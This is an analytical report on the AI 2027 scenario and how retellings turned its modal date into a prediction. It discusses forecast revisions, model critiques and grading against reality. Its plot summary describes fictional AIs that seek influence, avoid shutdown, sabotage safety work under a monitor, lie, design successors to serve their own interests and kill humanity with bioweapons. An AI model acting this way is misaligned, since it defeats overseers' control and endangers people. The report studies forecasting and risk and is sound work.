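# AI 2027 and its retellings: how a scenario came to be read as a prediction

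## What AI 2027 says, and what separates a scenario from a forecast

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman artificial intelligence (AI). Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025 as the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. The plot begins in mid-2025 and splits in October 2027 into two endings. In one, AI kills humanity in 2030. In the other, humans stay in charge, though only a few of them hold much power.

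Many people know AI 2027 only from news reports and YouTube videos, which often presented it as a prediction that AI would escape control in 2027 and then kill everyone. The AI Futures Project describes the text as "one of many possible futures", but a few lines later writes that "Our goal is predictive accuracy". Whether the retellings distorted it depends on exactly what AI 2027 claims, and on a few distinctions that are easy to miss.

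Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and left in 2024. In 2021 he wrote a similar but shorter piece, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which held up well. Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, specialises in forecasting the production and use of AI chips. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, these four wrote the content of the story and both endings, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, volunteered to rewrite it in a livelier style. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that he could not take credit for the forecast, or even for most of the writing.

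The group worked forwards from the present, asking at each step what would happen next, until it reached an ending. It then threw the draft away and started again, and repeated this many times. About 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing simulations of how advanced AI might develop) and comments from over 100 people informed the scenario. Five accompanying research supplements cover timelines, the speed of progress once AI does the research, computing power, the goals AIs might acquire, and security.

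### The plot

In AI 2027, the AI agents of mid-2025, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, look impressive in demonstrations but often fail in practice. OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever firm leads the field, builds the largest datacentres in the world and focuses its models on AI research above all else. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%. China, short of chips, nationalises its AI research in mid-2026 and starts gathering its computing power at a nuclear power plant. In late 2026, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil and 10,000 people protest in Washington.

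In February 2027, China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In March, OpenBrain's Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder, and 200,000 copies of it do as much work as 50,000 top programmers sped up thirty times. Agent-4 follows in September and is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it. Its goals are, roughly, to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. Agent-3, which monitors it, detects that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety work, as if they had been spending effort on sabotage. In October, a whistleblower leaks the safety researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while the leading Chinese project is two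 months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and by December 2027 OpenBrain has a superintelligence. Through 2028 Agent-5 advises politicians and generals and directs the building of robot factories. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate what looks like a peace treaty. Under it, both countries replace their systems with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, that cares about neither country. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors.

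In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way, so two members changing their minds would be enough to switch the outcome. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Researchers question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut the model down. They then build weaker systems that reason in readable English and gradually develop more capable ones. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and it obeys a committee of executives and officials. China's AI is still misaligned, but the American one makes a deal with it for a share of the resources in space, and humanity survives. In the launch post, Alexander thought "technofeudalism" was a fair word for rule by such a small group.

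The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them at each step. They then wrote the slowdown ending, based on what they thought was the most likely way for humans to keep control from the same starting point.

No AI escapes in 2027 in the scenario. Agent-4 stays in its datacentre because OpenBrain keeps giving it more work and more trust, and Agent-5 gains its power the same way. But the AI Futures Project describes December 2027 in the race ending as "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. It is fair to summarise that ending as humans losing control in 2027, but the claim that AI kills everyone that year is about two and a half years too early.

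### The milestones

AI 2027 includes a table of four milestones with dates. According to the heading of the date column, the dates apply only to the race ending. AI 2027 also gives each milestone a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 4 means a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in four weeks without AI.

| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the race ending | Multiplier |
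|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does all the coding of a top company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for all the cognitive work of AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | 250 |
| Superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

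The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), the supplement on dates, gives a stricter definition of a superhuman coder than the short one, and it requires far more than writing excellent code. Under this definition, a company has a superhuman coder once it could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast.

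The table does not include artificial general intelligence (AGI), the term most journalists use. In the story, OpenBrain *announces* in July 2027 that it has achieved AGI, but this is a company's claim about its own product, and *AI 2027* does not define the term. The authors' later work defines it, under the name "TED-AI", as an AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. It also replaces the superhuman coder with the automated coder, which exists once a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. A date for one of these milestones cannot be used as a date for another. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

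### Scenario and forecast, mode and median

A scenario is a detailed story of one way the future could go, however likely its author thinks it is. Military planners write scenarios about a war over Taiwan without necessarily expecting one. A forecast is a claim about the future with a stated or implied probability. "There is a 40% chance of this by the end of 2027" is a forecast, and so is "this will happen in 2027", which implies near-certainty.

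*AI 2027* is a scenario with forecasts attached, and the same date can appear in both. In the story, OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder in March 2027. The timelines supplement spreads the probability of that event over many years, with 2027 among the likeliest. For this forecast, the AI Futures Project assumes no catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or companies, and no major supply chain disruption. Its estimate of how quickly superintelligence would follow assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027, so any doubt about that date also applies to the December date for superintelligence.

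Forecasters have two common ways to summarize a probability distribution as one date. The mode, or modal year, is the year they judge most likely. The median is the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. These can differ by years, as the example below shows with invented numbers.

| Year in which the event happens | Chance (invented) | Chance that it has happened by the end of the year |
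|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 12% | 15% |
| 2027 | 25% | 40% |
| 2028 | 15% | 55% |
| 2029 | 10% | 65% |
| 2030 | 7% | 72% |
| Later or never | 28% | – |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. (The last row's 28% covers all later years combined, plus the possibility that the event never happens.) The running total passes 50% during 2028, so the median falls in 2028. Someone with these beliefs can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and also say that the event will probably not have happened by the end of 2027, since the chance of that is 60%.

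If a technology could come soon but could also hit an obstacle that delays it by decades, the probability is naturally concentrated in the near years, with a long tail after them. The tail makes the median later without changing the mode. The modal year is also not very informative without its probability, which could be 8%, 25% or 90%.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing the date. In the example, the event has a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and people would take a 40% chance of a house fire seriously. Saying "they never really thought it would happen in 2027" misreports these numbers about as badly as saying "they predicted it for 2027".

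*AI 2027* is set in the year Kokotajlo considered the single most likely, while its authors' median estimates were later. Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

### Why a plot is less likely than its date

All of this concerns a single event. A plot strings many events together, and every addition costs probability. Suppose, with the invented numbers again, that the key technology arrives in 2027 with a probability of 25%. For the race ending to follow, a good deal more has to happen. China has to steal a leading model, a later model has to turn out misaligned, the committee has to vote to continue, the American and Chinese AIs have to strike a bargain, and the resulting AI has to kill people rather than ignore them or keep them around. Give each of these five turns a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Then

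0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0078,

or just under 0.8%. The 50% is arbitrary, and the authors might put some of the turns much higher. At 80% each the product is still only about 8%. These five turns also leave out most of the detail in the text, such as the months, the vote count and the number of biological weapons.

In the 2026 podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the AXRP host suggested that many of the scenario's very concrete details were individually unlikely, as they would be in any specific account of the future. Lifland called this "pretty right", but added that on the most important points the authors had tried to write down what they thought most likely.

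Changing a few assumptions can greatly alter the course of a scenario. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later story from the AI Futures Project, makes two main changes to the assumptions in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's strongest rivals trail it by one month instead of three to nine, and Agent-4 resists when the company tries to shut it down. The writers say the rest of the story "unfolds very differently".

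However, an ending can be much more likely than any one plot that leads to it, because many plots can end the same way. Without the Chinese theft in the race ending, a misaligned AI might still take over. If twenty mutually exclusive stories each had a probability of 0.8% and all ended in extinction, the chance of extinction from those stories alone would be 16%. So the multiplication above is a good reason not to expect these events in this order, but a critic who wants to argue that the danger is small has to challenge the steps that most of the plots share, such as misalignment or the speed of progress.

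### Five questions for a retelling

In this report, a retelling is any article, video or talk that presents *AI 2027* to people who may not have read it. Five questions can be used to compare retellings with the original and with one another.

1. Which milestone carries the date? "Superhuman AI in 2027" could refer to the coder of March or the superintelligence of December, and the second of these arrives in 2027 only in the race ending.
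2. How confidently does the retelling state the date? "Will", "could" and "has a 40% chance" are three different claims.
3. Does it tell the mode and the median apart, or does it let the most likely year pass for the expected one?
4. Do both endings appear? And if they do, does the audience learn that the authors found the race ending more plausible when they wrote it?
5. Does the authors' disagreement appear? Five people signed the text, and at publication they did not share one median date.

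A ten-minute video has to drop most of a long text. Leaving out the nuclear power plant or the size of the protest in Washington does the viewer no harm, because it doesn't create a false belief. But if a presenter changes a claim, by turning "could" into "will" or moving the deaths from 2030 to 2027, the audience comes away believing something AI 2027 never said.

Some omissions change a story as much as rewriting it would, and these are hard to judge. If a video leaves out the slowdown ending, every sentence in it may be accurate, but extinction becomes the only ending instead of one of two. A useful test, for cuts and rewrites alike, is whether someone who knows only the retelling would give an event a different date or probability than the original supports.

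The AI Futures Project's own short summary has headings for 2025, 2026 and 2027, then goes straight to the two endings. It describes both, which many retellings do not, but it gives no year for the biological weapon, so a reader who stops there could easily place human extinction in 2027 or 2028. Alexander's summary in the launch post is only a paragraph long, but it gives a date, saying that a misaligned AI "could move against humans as early as 2030". The next sentence describes what happens if alignment succeeds.

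## How certain the original text says it is

Most of what *AI 2027* says about its authors' confidence is in the short introduction that opens its website. The rest is in footnotes, on an About page, and in expandable boxes between the chapters. Some of these statements describe the story as a forecast, others describe it as one path among many, and a few do both in the same sentence.

### The wording of a forecast

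The introduction begins with the words "We predict", but the prediction is only that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact over the next decade, bigger than that of the Industrial Revolution, with no year given. In the next sentence the AI Futures Project calls the scenario "our best guess about what that might look like". A best guess can still be improbable. For example, seven is the best guess for the total of two dice, but it is wrong five times out of six. However, people who give their best guess for when a train will arrive usually mean that they expect it around then, and a reader could easily take the scenario's description that way.

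The sentence "Our goal is predictive accuracy" best supports calling AI 2027 a prediction. It comes straight after a denial that the scenario is a recommendation. A footnote explains that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, whereas the authors hope their story does not come true. The sentence therefore answers the suspicion that they want this future, but doesn't show how likely they think it is. Still, they could have answered that suspicion by calling AI 2027 a thought experiment, and they chose to say they were aiming for accuracy.

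The authors also want readers to check their forecasts, and write that "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions" makes it possible to evaluate years later who was right. The AI Futures Project's About page offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds on an important forecast, and it invites people who disagree to bet against them. It also offers $2,500 for a good alternative scenario, which is consistent with treating AI 2027 as one story among several.

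The introduction then appeals to the authors' record. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario got many things wrong, they write, but it predicted four developments more than a year before ChatGPT:

- chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers
- inference scaling, or spending more computing power on each answer
- sweeping export controls on AI chips
- training runs that cost $100 million

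A good record is a reason to believe a forecast, and such a record would hardly matter if AI 2027 were meant only to explore a possibility. But these four successes concern near-term trends in technology and policy, so they support the chapters on 2025 and 2026 more than the ones about superintelligence.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, calls AI 2027 a "scenario-type prediction" in his endorsement. He then writes that "Nobody has a crystal ball" and recommends this type of writing because it helps people notice important questions, but he does not endorse the date.

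AI 2027 tells its story in the present tense, under headings such as "March 2027", with almost no hedges. The text in one of its boxes, "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027", is more cautious than the title. It starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which found that the length of coding task AIs can handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. If the trend keeps speeding up, AI 2027 says, then by March 2027 AIs could succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that would take a skilled human years. But it states "high uncertainty" about how long a task an AI must handle to count as a superhuman coder. It also reports that every forecaster who contributed placed 2027 among the likeliest years, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast of early 2027.

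### The wording of one path among many

AI 2027 says that people are usually too vague about the future, and that it gives specific events and numbers "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures". This explains a choice of style. It does not say how probable this particular future is compared with the others.

A little further on, AI 2027 calls its task "impossible". It compares predicting how superhuman AI in 2027 *would* go with predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. The year is a premise here, as in a military planner's war scenario, and the prediction is about what would follow from it. This is the closest the main text of the original introduction comes to stating that the date itself is uncertain.

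The clearest caveat is footnote 1, attached to the "best guess" sentence. Its wording appears in an undated copy of the AI Futures Project's introduction, hosted by a third party. The authors write that they "disagree somewhat" among themselves about AI timelines, that their median date for AGI is "somewhat longer" than the scenario depicts, and that the scenario shows "something like our mode". A reader of that version of the introduction can answer two of the five questions for a retelling, on mode and median and on the authors' disagreement, only from this footnote.

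The footnote is also very compressed. It does not explain "mode" or define AGI, and "somewhat longer" could mean one year or ten. It refers readers to the timelines supplement for numbers. According to a later addition to the website, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 when AI 2027 came out, about three years later than in the story. A reader who already knew the difference between a mode and a median could work out what the authors believed about the date, but anyone else had to look it up.

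The boxes contain broader warnings. In one, after the chapter on late 2026, the AI Futures Project calls the forecast up to that point "substantially more grounded than what follows". The years 2025 and 2026 are nearer, and the authors could extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 onwards, AI speeds up AI research in the story, so the trends steepen, and the authors find it much harder to predict by how much.

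Another box, at the October 2027 branch, is titled "Our uncertainty continues to increase". AI 2027 says that the scenario from then on involves guessing the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, and compares this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It describes its writers as "not particularly attached to this particular scenario" and says they explored many other branches. They continued the story anyway because, it says, much of the project's value would have been lost if they had simply asserted that a very intelligent system would find some way to win and ended there.

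The About page gives a slightly different point at which the scenario becomes less certain. The tabletop exercise that the AI Futures Project runs for outsiders begins in April 2027 of the scenario, because that is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". By then, a company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen it. This seems inconsistent with footnote 1, since the authors thought a superhuman coder would probably arrive later. But their reasons for choosing this period are about the situation, not the date. They think governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before someone automates research engineering, and that no company's security is likely to become good enough to stop China in the near future. After April, governments start to consider extreme moves. The misaligned Agent-4, the committee's vote and the biological weapons all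 come later.

The results of these exercises best illustrate the "many possible futures". Players start from the same position and most games end with superintelligence, but in some the AI follows human intentions and in others it is misaligned. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a world war.

Other caveats are about the plot. In the box on how Agent-3 thinks, AI 2027 assumes that AIs will stop reasoning in readable text. It says that if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story "would be importantly different and more optimistic". The race ending, in which humanity goes extinct, depends on humans failing to see what Agent-4 is planning. In a note in the AI Futures Project's PDF edition, the authors add that Agent-4 might well have escaped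 detection altogether. In another, they say they are "not at all confident" about how the Pentagon would pay OpenBrain, and that they picked one arrangement to be concrete.

### Five times slower or faster

The box after late 2026 also contains the only numerical range in these general warnings. During 2027, AIs go from mostly being able to do the job of an OpenBrain research engineer to outdoing all humans at everything. AI 2027 calls this "roughly our median guess" and says it could plausibly happen "up to ~5x slower or faster".

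This range is about how long that stretch of progress takes, which is roughly a year in the story. It does not tell the reader when the stretch begins. Here is what it does to the end date, first with the story's own starting point and then with a later one chosen only as an example:

| Stretch begins | Pace | Time it takes | Stretch ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Five times faster | About 10 weeks | March 2027 |
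| January 2027 | As in the story | 1 year | December 2027 |
| January 2027 | Five times slower | 5 years | End of 2031 |
| January 2030 | As in the story | 1 year | December 2030 |
| January 2030 | Five times slower | 5 years | End of 2034 |

So even someone who was sure that AIs would reach the starting level in January 2027 could accept this range and still not expect superintelligence until 2031. The starting year is also uncertain, and the two uncertainties are connected. In a note to an appendix of the PDF, the AI Futures Project writes that if the superhuman coder arrived later, it would expect slower progress afterwards too. If the first milestone is harder than expected, the next ones probably are as well.

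The word "median" in this box is easy to misread. The authors mean that the *pace* is close to their median, but they write in footnote 1 that the *date* is earlier than their median. A reader who opens the box but skips the footnote sees "2027" and "our median guess" in neighbouring sentences, and could reasonably conclude that the authors gave superintelligence an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

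### The website and the PDF

The PDF edition has the same story but a different foreword, without the best-known phrases from the website. The table below compares the PDF with the website before the authors revised its introduction in November 2025.

| Statement | Website | PDF |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is a "best guess" | Opening lines | Not in the foreword |
| "One of many possible futures" | Introduction, main text | Not in the foreword |
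| "Our goal is predictive accuracy" | Introduction, main text | Not in the foreword |
| The scenario is close to the mode, and the medians are later | Footnote 1 | Not in the foreword |
| It is "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence arrives by the end of the decade | Footnote 3 | Foreword, main text |
| "Much of this is guesswork" | Not in the introduction | Foreword, main text |
| The forecast is less grounded after 2026, and the pace could be five times slower or faster | Box after late 2026 | Appendix C |
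| Uncertainty grows again at the branch | Box in October 2027 | Appendix L |

The PDF omits the website's footnote 1. Its own note 1 is about whether people will let AI agents buy things without asking. The appendix on the superhuman coder repeats that 2027 is one of the most likely years, but it also leaves out that the authors' medians were later. The foreword refers readers to the website for details of the method.

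In other ways the foreword is more modest than the website's introduction. The AI Futures Project calls the result a scenario "that we thought was plausible", admits in the main text that it won't be right about everything, and says superintelligence could arrive at the end of the decade. But the foreword also claims that the authors have an "excellent track record in forecasting, especially on AI", which is bolder than anything in the website's introduction. A PDF reader therefore gets a franker general warning but misses the specific one, that the authors themselves expected things to take longer.

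The PDF puts the boxes in appendices after both endings, so someone who reads it from front to back gets to human extinction before the explanation of why everything after 2026 is less certain. Readers of either version can still get the main point from the explanation's title, "Why our uncertainty increases substantially beyond 2026". The title appears on the website's box and in a line at the end of the PDF's 2026 chapter that points to the appendix.

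### An early complaint and the edits of 2025

Soon after publication, an AI safety researcher who admired AI 2027 and largely agreed with it complained online that it put this caveat in inconspicuous places like footnote 1. He argued that writing a scenario by repeatedly asking for the most plausible next step produces a future in which nothing unexpected goes wrong. Surprises such as trade wars, terrorist attacks and new laws can delay a technology by more than they can speed it up. He therefore expected people to decide in hindsight that AI 2027 had been too fast, and he wished it had warned of this more visibly.

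Lifland replied that perhaps they should have signalled it more strongly. But he thought this might have been hard to do without losing credibility with many readers, because people outside the rationalist community (an online movement interested in reasoning and probability) have different norms about caveats. He also thought the first footnote was already fairly prominent. He conceded that the main chart they circulated may have been a mistake, because it showed the output of a model whose median was earlier than his own overall estimate. They had not had time to make a second chart.

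The point about credibility has some merit, since a general reader may take heavy hedging to mean that the authors don't believe their own story. But the readers Lifland had in mind most needed the caveat in the main text, because they were the least likely to know what a mode is or to suspect that a "best guess" could be earlier than the date the authors expected.

The authors did eventually put it there. The current website has three sets of dated additions:

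- **July 2025.** In the box on the superhuman coder, the AI Futures Project reports that updates to the forecast "push the median back 1.5 years" but leave 2027 as a serious possibility.
- **22 November 2025.** A note in the main text of the introduction, added "to prevent misunderstandings", explains that the authors don't know exactly when AGI will be built, that 2027 was their "modal (most likely) year" at publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A link leads to their latest forecasts.
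- **December 2025.** The superhuman coder box gets a corrected graph, and a remark that factors outside the model had made the authors' medians slightly longer, with Lifland's 2030 as the example.

The November note added little information, because footnote 1 already covered the mode and the medians. But people could now see this information without opening a footnote, and the note explained "modal" in two words. The July edit was easier to miss because it sits inside a box in the March 2027 chapter. Someone who read only the introduction that summer had no sign that the authors had moved their dates.

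The third-party copy of the AI Futures Project's introduction lacks the November note, so it gives a good idea of what people saw before the note was added. "We predict" and "our best guess" appear at the very top, with footnote 1 marked by a small number after the second sentence. "One of many possible futures" and "Our goal is predictive accuracy" appear lower, under the heading "What is this?". The copy is undated, but the complaint and Lifland's reply both mention footnote 1, so the footnote was there early on.

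Comparing versions like this can show what was available to a reader on a given date, but not how many people opened the footnote or what they remembered later. Even the phrase "to prevent misunderstandings" shows only that the authors were worried about misreadings by November 2025, not how common they were.

The layout does matter for judging what other people wrote, though. A journalist who opened the website in August 2025 could learn that the authors expected a later date than the one in the title only by opening footnote 1, looking inside the box in the March 2027 chapter, or following a link to the timelines supplement. A journalist who called superhuman AI in 2027 the authors' "best guess" was repeating the second sentence on the page, but one who wrote that AI 2027 said it *would* happen that year went beyond anything in the introduction, and against a line about "many possible futures"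 that was visible without opening any footnotes.

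## The authors' forecasts and revisions, 2018 to 2026

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the median date for AGI was 2028 for Kokotajlo, the lead author, and 2031 for Lifland. The "somewhat longer" in footnote 1 therefore meant about one year for Kokotajlo and about four for Lifland. Both moved their dates later over the next nine months, and in April 2026 they moved them earlier.

The table lists their median forecasts. The April 2026 figures come from Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the rest come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). A dash means that no separate forecast is on record.

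| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Machines match human intelligence | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | High-level machine intelligence | About 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | "Point of no return" | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | AGI (Kokotajlo), transformative AI (Lifland) | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | AGI | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 | – |
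| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| July 2025 | AGI | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
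| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Some of these dates are rough. Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of AGI by 2040 in 2018 and a 40% chance in early 2020, and the authors later guessed the medians from those numbers. For April 2026, they reported that their AGI medians had become earlier by about a year and a half, so the dates in the last row are the January dates minus that amount.

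Kokotajlo's median dropped by about forty years between 2018 and the end of 2020, although the milestone he was forecasting also changed. From publication to January 2026 it rose by only about two and a half years. Lifland was at first far more sceptical, partly because he suspected that people who choose to work on AI safety are biased towards early dates. In 2022 he found that he had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests, MATH and MMLU. He thinks he moved his forecast to 2035 in mid-2024 partly because he had since spent a lot of time with people who expected AGI soon. The two men's medians were eleven years apart when they began drafting the scenario in January 2024 and three years apart at publication.

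Two months before publication, Kokotajlo changed his forecast for the same milestone from 2027 to 2028. He said his main reason was an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing for the timelines supplement. He added that the argument probably convinced him because of events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

### The models behind the scenario's date

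The supplement contained two models of when a superhuman coder would arrive. The "benchmarks and gaps" model estimates when AIs will reach the top scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, then adds time for the gaps between doing well on these tasks and doing the real job. The "time horizon extension" model extrapolates METR's measurements to the point where AIs can handle tasks as long as a superhuman coder would need to.

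The AI Futures Project gives the models' medians as 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, because he put some weight on the models being flawed or incomplete, and because other methods mostly gave later dates. He added a year to get his AGI median of 2031.

The time horizon model started with tasks that take a human 15 minutes and assumed that this length would at first double every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have to manage tasks of ten years, and Jurkovic thought a month and a half was enough. They gave similar weight to two curves. In the exponential one, the doubling time stays the same. In the "superexponential" one, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the total time can never exceed

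4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The next table shows how long each curve takes to reach the two requirements. The times are based on 2,000 working hours in a year and leave out the model's speedup from AIs helping with research.

| Length of task required | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

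On the superexponential curve, the forecast date for a superhuman coder depends little on how hard the job is assumed to be. Raising the length of the tasks it must be able to complete from six weeks to ten years delays the date by only about eight months.

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique focused on this curve. He pointed out that it reaches infinity at the same time whatever the starting point, and cited a Reddit user who had changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. Titotal saw no good evidence for this curve, and many others also rise faster than an exponential. He also objected that the original model treated the 10% as certain, although it was among the assumptions that most affected the result.

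Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, removed one of the supporting arguments, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. But he defended using judgement where there was no data, and still thought the model was the "least bad" one available. He also said that someone who rejected the superexponential curve entirely but accepted the rest would still get a more than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

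In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave the main reason for expecting such a curve. An AI that beats the best humans at nearly every task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and an exponential trend never reaches infinity. This is a reasonable argument that the trend will bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show when, and the forecast date depends on that. Lifland said the method's two biggest limitations were that the curve's shape is hard to set and that people disagree wildly about how capable an AI has to be to automate coding.

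Lifland first wrote that titotal's critique would not significantly move the authors' overall median, then edited his reply to say that it plausibly would. The correction the authors announced in July 2025 made the median later by about a year and a half. The revised models had medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The correction was only partly a response to titotal, since Lifland had put a revised model online in early June, when most of the critique was already written.

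Lifland's AGI median went from 2031 to 2033 that month because of the corrected model and new evidence from METR. METR's randomised trial had found that experienced open-source programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and in November he said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

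The critique also exposed a problem with a graph that the authors had shared widely. It showed task lengths rising steeply until a superhuman coder arrived in early 2027, but the curve did not come from the published model. Lifland explained that he had drawn a simplified version in which each doubling took 15% less time than the one before, and had chosen that figure so that the coder would arrive at roughly the right point in the story. The authors replaced the illustration in December 2025, and nobody's forecast changed as a result.

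### A new model and a new milestone

Also in December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the two models with the AI Futures Model, which covers everything from the automation of coding to superintelligence. It measures progress against "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by improvements in algorithms and data. Companies cannot keep increasing their spending and hiring at the current rate, so the model predicts that progress will slow if AI has not automated much research within a few years. An extrapolation by calendar date would miss this slowdown.

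The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old ones, in significant part because it assumed that AIs would speed up research less before they could do all the coding. A second version of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, gives the difference as about three years. (The first two names are the usernames of Lifland and Brendan Halstead.)

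The model's forecast moved three to five years later, but the forecasters' own estimates moved less. Lifland's AGI median went from 2033 to 2035 based on early results, a smaller change because he had already allowed for the old model being wrong. Kokotajlo's went from around 2030 to December 2030. A claim that the authors now expected AGI three to five years later than before would have been false for Kokotajlo at any point since publication.

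The authors also switched from forecasting the superhuman coder to forecasting the automated coder. Replying to a reader's comment on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they called the new milestone somewhat weaker and more appropriate. A company might prefer its AIs to its human programmers well before it could run thirty times as many AIs as it has programmers, at thirty times their speed. On its own, this change of definition would make the forecast date earlier.

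In January 2026, Lifland's forecasts still differed from the model's. His median for the automated coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier. This put his two medians about three years apart, compared with about six in the model. He thought the model made the last stretch before AGI too slow because it left out AIs improving computer hardware and automating the wider economy.

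### Why a coder date is not an AGI date

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved four years, from 2031 to 2035. His coding forecast moved from 2030 to early 2032, but the 2030 date was for a superhuman coder and the 2032 date was for an easier milestone. His date for the original superhuman coder would presumably have moved further. Comparing the 2030 date with the 2035 date would wrongly suggest a five-year slip, since the first was for a superhuman coder and the second for AGI.

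The same mistake can also hide a change. Kokotajlo's AGI median slipped by roughly a year, from 2028 at publication to about mid-2029 in April 2026. But anyone who compared the original AGI median with his April 2026 automated-coder median, which was mid-2028, would think he had returned to his original view.

Comparing the story's date of March 2027 with his later date of December 2030 is even more misleading. The first is a modal date for a superhuman coder and the second is a median date for AGI, so the comparison makes a shift of about two and a half years look like almost four.

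### Grading the scenario against reality

In February 2026 Lifland published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which put progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. For each prediction, the authors estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, AI 2027 had the leading company reach a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

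The results for individual predictions varied a lot, as Lifland reported:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- Computing power grew mostly on schedule, except that probably no company had trained a model with substantially more of it than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.
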